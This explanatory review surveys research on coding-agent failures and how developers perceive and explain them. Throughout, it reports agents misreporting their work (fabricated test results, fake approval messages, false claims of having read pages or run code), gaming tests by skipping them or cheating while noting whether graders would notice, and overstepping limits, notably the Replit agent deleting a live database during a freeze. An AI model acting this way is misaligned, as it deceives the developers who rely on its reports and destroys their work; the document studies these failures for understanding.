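A search for "AI slop" mostly finds people who already dislike it, and the researchers dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. They collected the posts in September 2025. Claude Code assigned the labels, and one researcher then checked every label and changed 234.

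Some of the complaints may already be out of date. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share involving AI grew from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers either confirmed or rejected, the confirmed share rose by about 4.9 percentage points a quarter. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after the share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By April the share was back to about 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality".

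Better reports still take time to check. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated reproducers (code or steps meant to trigger a bug), compared with 5.14% of the others.

### Bug trackers, dislike buttons and screenshots

Developers also report faults to the companies that make the agents. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), Zhang, Dai and colleagues read 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Most of the causes were ordinary engineering problems, such as faulty connections to other services (21.4%) and bad configuration (15.9%). The model's behaviour was the cause in 10.0% of cases, and failure to follow an explicit instruction in 3.8%. When sorted by symptom, 1.0% of the reports concerned changes the user had not requested, and 1.2% concerned actions the agent falsely claimed to have taken.

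These figures are low partly because the researchers do not count a model's occasional wrong answer or misunderstanding as a bug, though they think a tool that consistently misreads an instruction may have one. They studied only closed reports and removed any that did not describe a real defect. They also say that users rarely report occasional errors. A developer whose agent ignored a rule once and obeyed it on the next attempt has little to put in a bug report.

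Some apparent disobedience turns out to be a bug. In 38 cases, the agent seemed to disobey because compaction had removed critical information from its history.

Users of the product forum for Cursor, an AI code editor, report both alignment failures and ordinary software faults. *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (2026) puts poor instruction-following in the same category as endless planning loops, frozen windows and crashes on startup. Developers trying to get work done may experience these as the same kind of problem, but the category can't be used to separate an agent that doesn't follow instructions from a program that malfunctions.

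*Wink* (2026) describes an editor with a "Dislike" button for the coding agent. The researchers read the disliked sessions and distinguished failures to follow instructions from unrequested changes. Clicking the button takes almost no effort, so developers may use it to report irritations too small for a forum post, but researchers then have to work out what the developer disliked.

The most alarming reports come from X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched for screenshots and shared conversations that might show scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour from 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, Claude wrote a fake message approving a deployment, deployed the website and then claimed the user had sent the message. In another, a coding agent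 repeatedly said it had fixed a dashboard and produced false data to make the fix look real. The agent later said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry".

People who post such screenshots often believe that the agent was pursuing a goal of its own. The researchers suggest something similar, that agents which deploy code despite a ban may have acquired coding as an implicit goal. The screenshots are weak evidence for this, because an agent's later explanation is newly generated text and the model may have no accurate record of why it acted. The search also favoured dramatic cases, because its terms included words for deception and expressions of shock.

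Most of the incidents are fairly modest. A language model scored each post from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted those that scored at least 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue limited to cases where the agent clearly and deliberately acted against the user's intention, lists 44 and classifies 25 of them as involving both overreach and deception.

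### What users remember

Forum posts can show that a failure happens, but not how many people have encountered it, so Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents in July and August 2026. Of these users, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and 84% used agents to build software features.

The survey first asked participants to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and those failures covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read five short stories based on Reddit posts, each about a different category, and said whether they had experienced anything similar. In all 23 categories, at least one participant said they had.

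The gap between experiencing a failure and recalling it was widest for flattery. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about it had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked for an example. Across all the categories, how often people recalled a failure was almost unrelated to how many had experienced it, with a rank correlation of −0.06 (0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one). A failure's frequency on Reddit was also almost unrelated to how many had experienced it, with a correlation of 0.03.

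Mittal and colleagues attribute the gap to memory, since people recognize far more than they can recall unaided. The survey's design probably widened it. People asked for one example tend to pick the most striking, and 73 people with one story each could easily miss several categories even if they remembered everything. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the estimates of experience are rough, which tends to weaken a correlation. Prompting can also lead people to over-report, because someone who reads a believable story may claim an experience that was only a little like it.

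A developer's best anecdote is a poor guide to what usually goes wrong, and so are the examples developers give in interview studies.

### Why the worst failures are hard to notice

Participants also rated how severe each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, both from 1 to 5. They generally rated more severe failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the 23 categories. Bypassing a security control had the highest severity (4.24), followed by exposing information (4.14). Severity was much lower for being wrong about which tools the agent has (1.83) and asking for permission too often (1.93). Participants judged both false accounts of the agent's own work and consequential steps taken without asking to be severe and hard to notice.

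The ratings don't show whether hidden failures are worse because nobody stops them in time, or whether people find them more alarming because they are hidden. They do show that familiarity makes a failure seem milder. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe and 0.48 points easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it.

The second difference is less surprising than it looks, because developers can report having experienced a failure only if they noticed it. If an agent disabled a security check last month and the developer never found out, they will truthfully say that this has never happened to them. The survey therefore measures how many people have caught each kind of failure. Participants were more likely to report having experienced the kinds they rated as easy to notice (a correlation of 0.46), but this could mean either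 that visible failures are more common or that people catch more of them.

### Is specification gaming rare or unseen?

Fifteen of 17 participants had used an agent that gave in to their opinion despite evidence against it. Only four had experienced specification gaming, which made up 1.9% of the failures reported on Reddit. Specification gaming may be rare enough that most developers needn't worry about it, or they may be missing it, in which case passing tests are weaker evidence that code works than they think.

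The survey figure is imprecise, because four out of 17 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to nearly 50%. The participants also included product designers and managers, who may rarely give an agent work with tests it could game.

Developers probably miss some cases of agents gaming tests, because they see a passing test, which is what they wanted. They will find out only if they read the code or run into the bug later. Flattery is easier to notice because it appears in the agent's reply, which the user can hardly avoid reading.

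*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) looked at 467 episodes in which agents cheated on programming tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification. In 97% of them, the agent recognized the conflict in its written reasoning. In 35%, it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. The agents' reports to users varied widely between models, and some included a line saying that all the tests had passed, which gives a developer who reads only that line no reason to look further.

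Other failures are even harder for users to see. In the *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* benchmark, the most common problem was that agents did not read, or misread, files their work depended on. This happened in 22% to 33% of the cases where they wrote code, and in up to 98.5% of the cases where they ran or tested it. The result can still be correct by luck, and few people would report this kind of failure on Reddit.

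The two experiments show that an agent can knowingly game a specification and still send a report that looks normal, so the count of four participants in 17 is better read as a minimum. Neither experiment shows how often agents game specifications in everyday work.

### Why the trends point in different directions

From January 2025 to June 2026, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of the failures reported on Reddit. This decline is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that, over nearly the same period, broken instructions made up a growing share of the failures in session logs.

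Part of the explanation is that shares add up to 100%, so one kind of failure's share can fall simply because another kind becomes more common. On Reddit, the share of complaints about wasted time and money, and about stopping too early, grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people gave them larger tasks, where waste is more noticeable.

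The logs are subject to the opposite effect because they include coding errors. Suppose that 100 logged failures include 35 broken instructions and 30 coding errors. If agents then make half as many coding errors and the number of other failures stays the same, broken instructions rise from 35% to 41% of the total. Faulty code did shrink as a share of the logged failures. Mittal and colleagues excluded failures of pure ability, so improved programming skill would have affected their shares much less.

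This does not account for all of the fall on Reddit. The monthly trend implies that complaints about waste and early stopping grew from roughly 24% to 34% of the total. Among the remaining complaints, the share about failures to follow instructions or plans still fell from about 41% to 31%.

Different definitions may explain some of what is left. In only about half of the Reddit group did the agent break an explicit instruction. In most of the other cases, it departed from an agreed plan or skipped a step the user expected. The published trend covers the whole group, so departures from the plan may account for much of the decline.

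People may also have become less inclined to post. Developers have to correct an agent every time it breaks a rule that matters, but they write about it on Reddit only while it still seems surprising or outrageous. By 2026, an agent ignoring instructions was hardly surprising. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the figures for flattery fit it well. In the survey, 13 of 16 people had experienced flattery, yet it made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit.

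It is also possible that agents now break fewer instructions, since the overall failure rate in the logs fell.

The figures from X rose much faster. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, nearly five times as many. Posts about possible scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so a general rise in interest doesn't explain the increase. But the incident counts aren't adjusted for how many people were using agents or how much work they gave them. The researchers acknowledge that greater use of agents, or more people posting good evidence, could be responsible. Incidents could therefore have increased even if each agent misbehaved less often. None of these three studies counted both the instructions developers gave and the ones agents broke, so they can't show whether agents have become better at following instructions.

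## What developers think the tool is

The failures developers expect depend partly on what they think the tool is. Someone who thinks of it as an inexperienced colleague will look for clumsy code, and someone who thinks of it as a search engine will look for outdated answers. Neither has much reason to expect an invented test result. Four views of the tool recur in interviews, surveys and chat logs: a junior colleague, a reference work, a tool that executes instructions, and a collaborator. None of the studies measures how many developers hold each view, and one person can hold several.

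### The junior colleague

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and AI tools. Participants often compared the AI to a junior colleague. One treated it as "my colleague who is slightly a junior engineer" and trusted it, "but not 100%". Those who made the comparison were more likely to describe careful review and less likely to report accepting suggestions wholesale.

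Comparing a coding agent to a junior engineer leads developers to expect mistakes of inexperience, such as a forgotten edge case, which are mostly capability failures. It also leads them to assume that the agent will behave like a person in other ways. A junior engineer usually remembers last week's correction, but an agent may start its next session without it unless someone has written it into an instruction file or the product carries it over. Most junior engineers would also admit that they hadn't run the tests, whereas false progress reports are common among agents' recorded failures.

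O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*. One of them, an engineering professor with 50 years' experience, said that working with someone for a long time shows you what they can and can't do, but that he had no such sense of GitHub Copilot because its performance was "really variable".

After the security interviews, 14 of the 15 developers did a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. They could choose to write code for updating user profiles, set up a new project, or repair an upload function that mixed up different users' files. The instructions didn't mention security. Bappy and colleagues report that none of the 14 mentioned it in their first prompt either, although one passage of the paper gives the number as 12.

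Only two participants found a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One saw that the generated code took the user's ID from the incoming request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any concerns remained, and its answer covered a kind of attack he hadn't thought of.

Leaving security out of the first prompt is compatible with the junior-colleague model, since a senior engineer might give a junior a short brief and check the work afterwards. But the other 12 participants either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities, even though they had just been interviewed on the subject.

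The setting may explain some of this, since nobody was going to deploy the code and one participant said he wouldn't have accepted the same result at work. The participants also had only one to five years of experience, so more senior engineers might have done better. Bappy and colleagues conclude that thinking of the tool as a junior engineer affects how developers describe their work more reliably than it affects how they do it. Fourteen sessions are too few to tell whether people who used the comparison did any better than people who didn't.

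### The reference work

One developer in the security study called AI output "a reference, not the final code". This view leads a developer to expect factual errors and check for them, but it doesn't cover where the answer came from.

The scientists O'Brien interviewed had largely replaced search engines and software manuals with ChatGPT, and several thought it worked like the tools it had replaced. One said it "uses a ranking algorithm just like Google". Another spoke of its "database", a third compared it to the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, and a fourth believed it could run Python and R by itself. The scientists program for research and are not professional developers. O'Brien recruited them through a survey in May 2024, so their beliefs concern older tools.

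Some of the scientists asked the model to explain its own code instead of checking the code against another source. One accepted an unfamiliar function because "it gave a good paragraph about it". The same model wrote the code and the paragraph, so a mistake in one could easily recur in the other.

### Asking for abilities the tool lacked

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) searched for users' mistaken beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with a free chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and its configuration is public. It could only exchange text. It had no web access, couldn't run code or open files, and kept no memory of earlier conversations. Users whose prompts relied on any of these abilities were asking for something the chatbot could not do.

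The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code and flag possible cases. They then removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, and read the remaining 754 by hand. In 450 of these, at least one prompt assumed the tool had one of eight abilities it lacked. Some conversations appear in more than one row below.

| What the prompt presupposed | Conversations | Example |
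|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other live source | 221 | "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast" |
| Calculating as a calculator does | 85 | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" |
| Running code | 84 | "can you run the above code and test if it works" |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | "draw a picture for function gauss(0,1)" |
| Remembering an earlier conversation | 8 | "do you remember our last convo?" |
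| Reaching the user's own computer | 7 | "copy the code to my clipboard" |
| Knowing about software newer than its training data | 6 | "Migrate ths code to the latest openai api" |
| Clearing the conversation on command | 5 | "clear" |

A prompt is only indirect evidence of what its author believes. Someone who asks a chatbot to run code may think it can, may be testing it, or may have pasted in a homework question without reading it closely. The researchers saw signs of pasted coursework in 79 of the 450 conversations. One user asked the model for random numbers in a chess-like game, then questioned whether any program had produced them, and received the reply that they were "purely hypothetical examples".

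The researchers dropped several categories because the wording was too ambiguous. For example, a user who asks whether some code will "work" might expect the model to run it, or might only want its opinion. The researchers call the remaining cases potential misconceptions. The 450 does not measure how common such beliefs are, since the screening models may have missed many cases.

The chatbot often didn't correct the mistake. A keyword search found an explicit refusal, such as "I cannot", in 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The rate was 62.9% when users wanted images or other non-text output, but only 25.3% when they wanted the chatbot to read something online. It is easier for a text-only chatbot to make up a summary of a web page it hasn't read than to fake a picture. In one conversation, it offered "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the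 page. In another, a user asked it to test some code if it could, and it claimed to have done so on another website.

A model's inability to open a page is a capability failure. Its claim to have read the page is harder to attribute to inability, because the same models gave other users the honest answer, that they couldn't browse. They were therefore able to give that answer, which meets the first condition of the 2021 test for an alignment failure. It is less certain that they could detect, in that conversation, that the user wanted the honest answer.

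Invented results may also sustain the mistaken belief. When each internet address is counted as one user, 26 of the 144 users who assumed the tool had web access did so in more than one conversation, compared with none of the 62 who asked for non-text output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people stop asking for pictures once they see that none appears, whereas a plausible summary gives them no reason to stop. But users whose requests visibly failed may have left for another service, which would produce the same pattern in the logs even if they had learned nothing.

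The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, before today's coding agents. Many of the requests would now succeed, because an agent can run code and often read web pages. Developers can still misjudge these abilities, sometimes by underestimating them. One machine-learning engineer in the security study realised only during the session that the agent could run scripts on a computer, and was alarmed that "it can do anything it wants". An agent's greater abilities also make false reports more believable. In 2023, a developer who knew the chatbot couldn't run code could dismiss any claim that it had tested something. The same claim from a present-day agent may well be true, so the developer has to check it.

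### The tool that executes instructions

Some developers see the agent as a tool that does what they prompt it to do. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) also takes roughly this view, describing agents as tools that follow the developer's prompt, though it adds that their behaviour is hard to predict. One respondent to the paper's survey described using an agent "to type up what I think".

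A developer who thinks this way expects failures to start with the prompt, which is often sensible. The developer who asked for pagination and got endless scrolling could have avoided the problem by adding one sentence. But developers who hold this view overlook failures in which the instruction was clear, and these were common in the session logs. Rewording a rule may not help much if the agent registered it and broke it anyway.

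An agent that only carries out instructions can also cause trouble, because it will carry out mistaken ones. A developer in the security study complained that his preferred agent accepted whatever he told it, accurate or not, and said he would make it "more critical of the user's opinion".

### The collaborator

Ververs and colleagues began with material published in 2025 by four experienced programmers who had adopted agents early: Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger, Mitchell Hashimoto and Simon Willison. All four decided for themselves what to build and whether the result was good enough. Agents did much of the work between those two decisions, but in a supporting role.

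The researchers then ran a survey in August and September 2026 to see whether this still held. They kept answers from 242 people, 171 of whom used coding agents at least monthly. The respondents came from the researchers' own networks and from LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the percentages describe this group and not developers in general.

The survey listed 19 activities and asked whether the human or the agent should do each. Among agent users, 86% said the human should mainly or entirely make the final judgment that a change is ready to ship, and 84% would leave throwaway prototypes mainly or entirely to the agent. For reviewing a change for gaps and risks, 36% favoured the human, 36% favoured the agent, and the rest said both equally. Judging which information matters for a task and dividing the work into pieces a person can review had become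 shared jobs, though the early adopters had kept both for themselves.

36% of agent users agreed that for many tasks they trusted their AI tools more than themselves, and 47% disagreed. Heavier users were more likely to agree. Ververs and colleagues think people learn to trust agents through experience, but people who already trust them may use them more, and a single survey can't show which came first. 58% of agent users worried about becoming too reliant on AI tools, and this share did not vary with use.

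Survey respondents also described what they would be comfortable delegating completely. Those who didn't use agents would mostly hand over only small, well-defined tasks. Almost all heavy users would hand over substantial coding work, along with much more of the decision-making.

When 154 people described in their own words how they would like to work with an agent, the researchers found three notions of collaboration in the answers. Most people thought of the work as separate steps, some for the human, some for the agent and some for both. They would hand a step to the agent when the goal was clear and the result was easy to check. They preferred to work closely with the agent when the code was unfamiliar or they expected the agent to be unreliable, often by questioning it until they understood what it had written.

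A second notion of collaboration was based on personal preference, with no engineering reason given. It appeared in 14 answers, including one from a person who had been coding for almost 30 years and never wanted to write another line. Respondents with the third, holistic notion took collaboration to mean the whole process of building software, including the parts that the agent does alone.

These differences affect what developers count as a failure. If an agent finishes a plan and starts coding without asking, a developer who sees planning and coding as separate steps may think it overreached, while one who sees them as a continuous process may be pleased. Ververs and colleagues expect such differences to cause friction within teams.

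A developer who thinks of the agent as a collaborator will expect misunderstandings and try to resolve them by talking. This can fail because the agent may agree to a plan and then depart from it, or the harness may drop the agreement when it shortens the conversation history.

The survey gives some idea of how convincing the exchange can feel. It asked about "togetherness", meaning how well two partners grasp each other's thinking and aims. Among people who reported moderate or high togetherness with both, about as many gave the higher rating to their best experience with an agent as to their best experience with a human programming partner. These ratings come from only one side, and a human partner might remember the session differently and say so.

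### Accountability stays with the developer

Developers rarely shift responsibility for code to the tool, whatever they call it. In the survey, 90% of agent users and 94% of non-users agreed that a developer should be as accountable for an agent's defective code as if they had written it themselves. Most also accepted that the defect might be the AI's error. They evidently distinguish between causing a fault and being accountable for it. This limits the comparison with a colleague, because a junior engineer is accountable for at least some of their own work.

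The four early adopters agreed on this principle but differed on what checking it required. Ronacher reviewed every line. Hashimoto insisted on a thorough manual review before release, and Willison wanted proof that the code works. Steinberger admitted that he no longer read most of the code and relied on knowing how the system fitted together. A developer who accepts full responsibility may therefore still check very little of what the agent wrote.

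### The dispute over human terms

Researchers disagree about whether to describe language models in human terms. Ververs and colleagues distinguish three positions. Some writers reject such terms or advise great caution. Others consider them a practical way to talk about how models behave, and possibly the only one. A third group avoids the philosophical question by defining a trait as something measurable and then measuring it. The positions overlap. Ververs and colleagues, who take the practical view, cite the researcher Murray Shanahan for the cautious view and work he co-wrote for the practical one.

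Human terms for these tools are hard to avoid. Ronacher dislikes even the word "agent", because "agency and responsibility should remain with humans", but says he has no better word. Ververs and colleagues insist that agents are tools, but in the same passage they say the central issue is whether the agent understands the prompt as intended.

Calling the tool a "junior engineer" is a quick way to convey to a newcomer that its code needs review. But the phrase also suggests someone who learns from correction and reports honestly. In the security study, people who used the comparison described more careful habits but did not consistently show them, which offers some support for both sides. The study did not test the effect of the words themselves. That would require an experiment in which some developers hear the agent described as a colleague and others hear the same agent described as a tool.

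Comparisons with machines can mislead too. The chatbot users who asked for an exact calculation or typed "clear" were treating a language model as ordinary software. Only eight of the 450 conversations assumed that the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, an expectation closer to what one would have of a person. But O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose misconceptions that leave clear traces in a log. Someone who wrongly believes that an agent always reports its work honestly may read the report and move on to the next task, leaving no such trace.

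## How developers explain a failure

There appears to be no published study in which developers chose among possible causes of a coding agent's failure. The closest is a survey by Mittal and colleagues, which covered how serious and noticeable the failures were and what participants would do about them, but none of its reported questions was about why the agent had failed. Whether developers attribute failures to the agent's limited ability or to a wrong goal therefore has to be inferred from interviews, forum posts and session logs.

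These sources suggest that many developers hold both views at once, and that some mainly blame their own prompt or the permissions they had granted. Nobody has measured the proportions. Explanations of the agent's behaviour fall roughly into five kinds:

- the model is not able enough
- the request was unclear
- the agent lost the context
- the agent disregarded the developer
- training taught the model to look successful

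Only explanations based on the model's ability describe capability failures. Explanations based on disregard or training describe alignment failures, provided the model could have done the work. If the request was unclear or the context was lost, the model may have been unable to tell what the developer wanted, and then neither term fits.

### One skipped test, five explanations

A Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' study asked an agent to make some failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. The next test run would show no failures, although the bug was still there. The user's one-line account leaves out what the agent had been told earlier and what it reported afterwards, so any of the five explanations could be right. Each implies something different that the developer could check.

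| Explanation | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not able enough | It also fails when repairing the code is the whole task | Ask for the fix alone |
| The request was unclear | It repairs the code once it is told that the tests must run unchanged | Restate the request |
| The agent lost the context | It obeys an earlier rule, such as "never edit the tests", once the rule is back in its context | Start a fresh session with the rule at the top |
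| The agent disregarded the developer | It skips tests even when a ban is recent and plain | Forbid skipping |
| Training taught the model to look successful | With skipping forbidden, it finds another way to a clean test run and leaves this out of its report | Forbid skipping, then read the changes for other shortcuts |

The developer should undo the agent's changes before each check and alter one thing at a time. Someone who rewrites the request and opens a fresh session at the same time cannot tell which change helped. Models also give different answers to the same prompt, so one run is weak evidence.

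If the agent repairs the code when asked only for the fix, it was able to do so, but failure doesn't prove it couldn't, because another prompt might have worked. An agent's statements about what it can do are poor evidence. Another user in the Reddit study had an agent that said it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to a Gmail account. Inability also only partly explains why the agent skipped the test, because an agent that can't fix a bug can usually say so.

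"Make the failing tests pass" is a loose request, but most test tools count skipped tests separately from passed ones, so by skipping tests the agent did not meet even the literal request. If a clearer request produces a proper repair, the developer may reasonably blame the original wording, but the result also shows that the model was capable of the repair all along. That capability is half of the 2021 test for an alignment failure. The other half is whether the model could tell what the original request meant. One way to check is to ask the model, in a new session, what a developer who types that sentence probably wants.

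Better behaviour in a fresh session does not prove that a rule had gone missing from the old one, because starting over also removes failed attempts, misleading error messages and the rest of the history. Where the tool allows it, reading the text the harness sent to the model is a more reliable check.

Disregard and training are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict that the agent will break a clear ban. If the agent gives instructions too little weight, it should break rules about file names about as often as comparable rules about tests. If training taught it to look successful, it should mostly break rules that keep it from looking successful. A developer would need to see many violations to tell which explanation fits.

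### What users found when they ran such checks

The most detailed account of someone trying these checks is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 Redwood Research essay by Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety organisation's chief scientist. Greenblatt is an atypical developer who gives agents large research tasks with results that are hard to check, and often leaves them to run unattended. His observations are mostly about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

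When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it had not. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch to other work while it waits for something. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually converted the program, it answered that it had not.

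The model could evidently recognise that the work was incomplete, though perhaps only once someone had raised the question. Greenblatt isn't sure how well it could draw on that knowledge while it worked. The wording of a pointed question can also influence the answer. He found that a model asked to look for issues sometimes took the request as a hint that there was one. In one case, the model repeatedly asked where the issue was when none existed.

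Explicit rules had mixed results. Greenblatt told the model to work thoroughly and to overcome its bias towards stopping early, but it often stopped early anyway. A checklist helped somewhat, as did making the agent call in a second agent as a reviewer, though the first agent sometimes dismissed the reviewer's objections by citing nonexistent time limits. He then had the harness keep the agent running until it output a sentence saying it had finished the checklist. Sometimes it output the sentence without finishing the checklist, which is hard to blame on an unclear request. But he could often prevent the worst cheating by spelling out what counted as cheating, which suggests that some of it did depend on the wording.

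Fresh context often helped too. Greenblatt would have one agent review the work, then give whatever was missing to a new agent with an empty context window. He also noticed that Opus 4.5 tended to declare a task finished just before its context window filled up. He suspects the model learned to do this because running out of space was risky in training. If he is right, a fresh session can improve an agent's behaviour even when the agent has not lost any instructions.

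A programmer commenting on the LessWrong essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described two problems with Opus 4.6 that seem to have different causes. When a program had a design flaw, the model would identify the right solution, say that it would take too long and apply a superficial patch. Inability can't explain this, because when the programmer made the model undo the patch, it carried out the proper solution, usually in less time than the patch had taken. The programmer had also never seen it finish replacing a function that was called in more than about a hundred places, even with a very large context window. In that case, the model may well have been unable to do the task.

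### Specialists struggle too

Researchers need a good deal of evidence to identify one cause of a failure, even when they have the agent's full record. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), reviewers examined 263 failed runs. They looked at the request, the feedback, the agent's visible actions, its changes to the files, the scores for each response and the results of running the final program. They then chose the earliest mistake that the evidence supported and that explained the outcome.

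Even this procedure shows where a run went wrong more clearly than why. One of the reviewers' categories covers agents that left out a behaviour they had been told about. Such an agent may have lost the instruction, ignored it or been unable to carry it out. Developers usually have less evidence and less time than the reviewers. Tang and colleagues' annotators also often disagreed about causes.

Two studies of failed runs suggest that missing information is seldom the main problem. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) found that most failures came from flawed reasoning, such as persisting with a strategy that had already failed. *Failure as a Process* found that agents more often misuse the information they have than lack the ability to solve the task. One agent, for example, got the message "sudo: not found", which means that a program for running commands as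 an administrator isn't installed, but concluded that it lacked permission.

Neither answer to the central question, "it can't" or "it won't", fits that mistake very well. The model could probably have explained the message correctly if someone had asked, so it is odd to call this a limit of ability, and there is no sign that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal. People make similar slips in arithmetic they learned years ago. Surveys that offer developers only those two answers would misclassify such slips.

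The cause may also lie outside the model. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) distinguishes between task difficulty, model limitations and constraints imposed by the surrounding software. It notes that researchers lack a systematic understanding of how an agent's behaviour leads to particular failures. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. On the *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* benchmark, an agent's design and the interfaces of its tools also affected how often it misbehaved.

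### Experiments on blame

Most experiments on how people explain AI failures have studied lay people, and many of the tasks were unrelated to programming. The results give some idea of what developers might think, but developers know more about software and have more chances to test their explanations.

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, a small study from 2023, found that people without AI expertise tended to take a failed instruction as a sign that the model couldn't do the task, when different wording might have worked. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) observed 16 people with little or no background in machine learning as they used chatbots for help with PowerPoint and Excel. Most struggled to see how the wording of a prompt affected the answer, and they often followed wrong advice exactly. Someone who doesn't see that connection is unlikely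 to think of rewording the request as a check. Both studies predate today's coding agents.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how members of the public in Britain and the United States assign blame to an AI system and its user. In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money. The system did so by hacking into bank accounts, which the user had not suggested. On a blame scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 78 on average and the user 45.

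A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who had made the decisions.

| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

The ratings depended heavily on who had chosen the method. When the AI had chosen it, the ratings hardly changed if the AI had also chosen the goal. The skipped test resembles the middle row, since the developer set a harmless goal and the agent picked an illegitimate way to reach it. If developers judged as these participants did, they would put most of the blame on the agent rather than on their own request.

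The comparison is limited because skipping a test is a nuisance, not a crime like hacking a bank. The stories also stated exactly what the AI had done and made clear that it was capable, so participants never had to decide whether it had failed because it lacked the ability. When participants in the first experiment explained their ratings, they mentioned capability in 6% of the answers and intention or foreseeability in 26%.

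In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer who built the AI. Participants saw this developer as a major cause, and they attributed less of the outcome to the user but no less to the AI. People may therefore accept that bad training caused a failure and still blame the tool.

For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts, including some who did not use chatbots. Participants saw seven invented conversations in which an AI did something wrong, such as belittling a user who needed encouragement or making up attractions for a holiday in Hawaii. For every kind of behaviour, they criticised the AI both for failing to do its job and for breaching social expectations. Even an apparent lie can therefore strike people partly as a malfunction. The interviews suggest that ordinary users distinguish less sharply than researchers do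 between a broken tool and a badly behaved one.

*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) summarises a 2026 study of 30 programmers by Seo, Deldari and Mentis. As the AI contributed more, the participants attributed more of the code to it, but their willingness to be accountable for the result stayed fairly stable. Ververs and colleagues found similar views in their survey.

### The Replit database

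In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a venture capital investor, spent about 100 hours building an app with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent was not to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

In his posts at the time, Lemkin wrote that the agent "ignores all orders". The AI Incident Database quotes him on a change he had not requested: "I told it 11 times in ALL CAPS DON'T DO IT." TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that on 17 July he also accused the agent of "lying and being deceptive all day" by covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

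The agent's messages seemed to support him. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, his screenshots showed it admitting that it had broken a rule in the project's instruction file by changing the database without permission. It said it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. It also told him that the deletion could not be reversed, but he recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and described causes that were mostly outside the model. Replit's product had used the same database for previewing, testing and running the live app. Masad also said, according to TechTarget, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

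Missing documentation could explain why the agent was wrong about recovering the data. According to a description quoted in The Stack, the rollback feature covered database changes. But an agent needs no documentation, and hardly any ability, to obey a freeze, because it only has to leave things alone. The agent may not have known that its command would erase the data, but it was not supposed to run the command at all.

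The agent therefore seems more likely to have disregarded the rule than to have been unable to follow it, though the reports aren't enough to confirm this. The agent could cite the rule after the deletion, but that doesn't show that the rule was in its context when it ran the command. Its talk of panic is even weaker evidence. When one of Greenblatt's agents said it had been looking for an excuse to stop, he doubted that its answer was much better evidence than another AI's interpretation of the same transcript.

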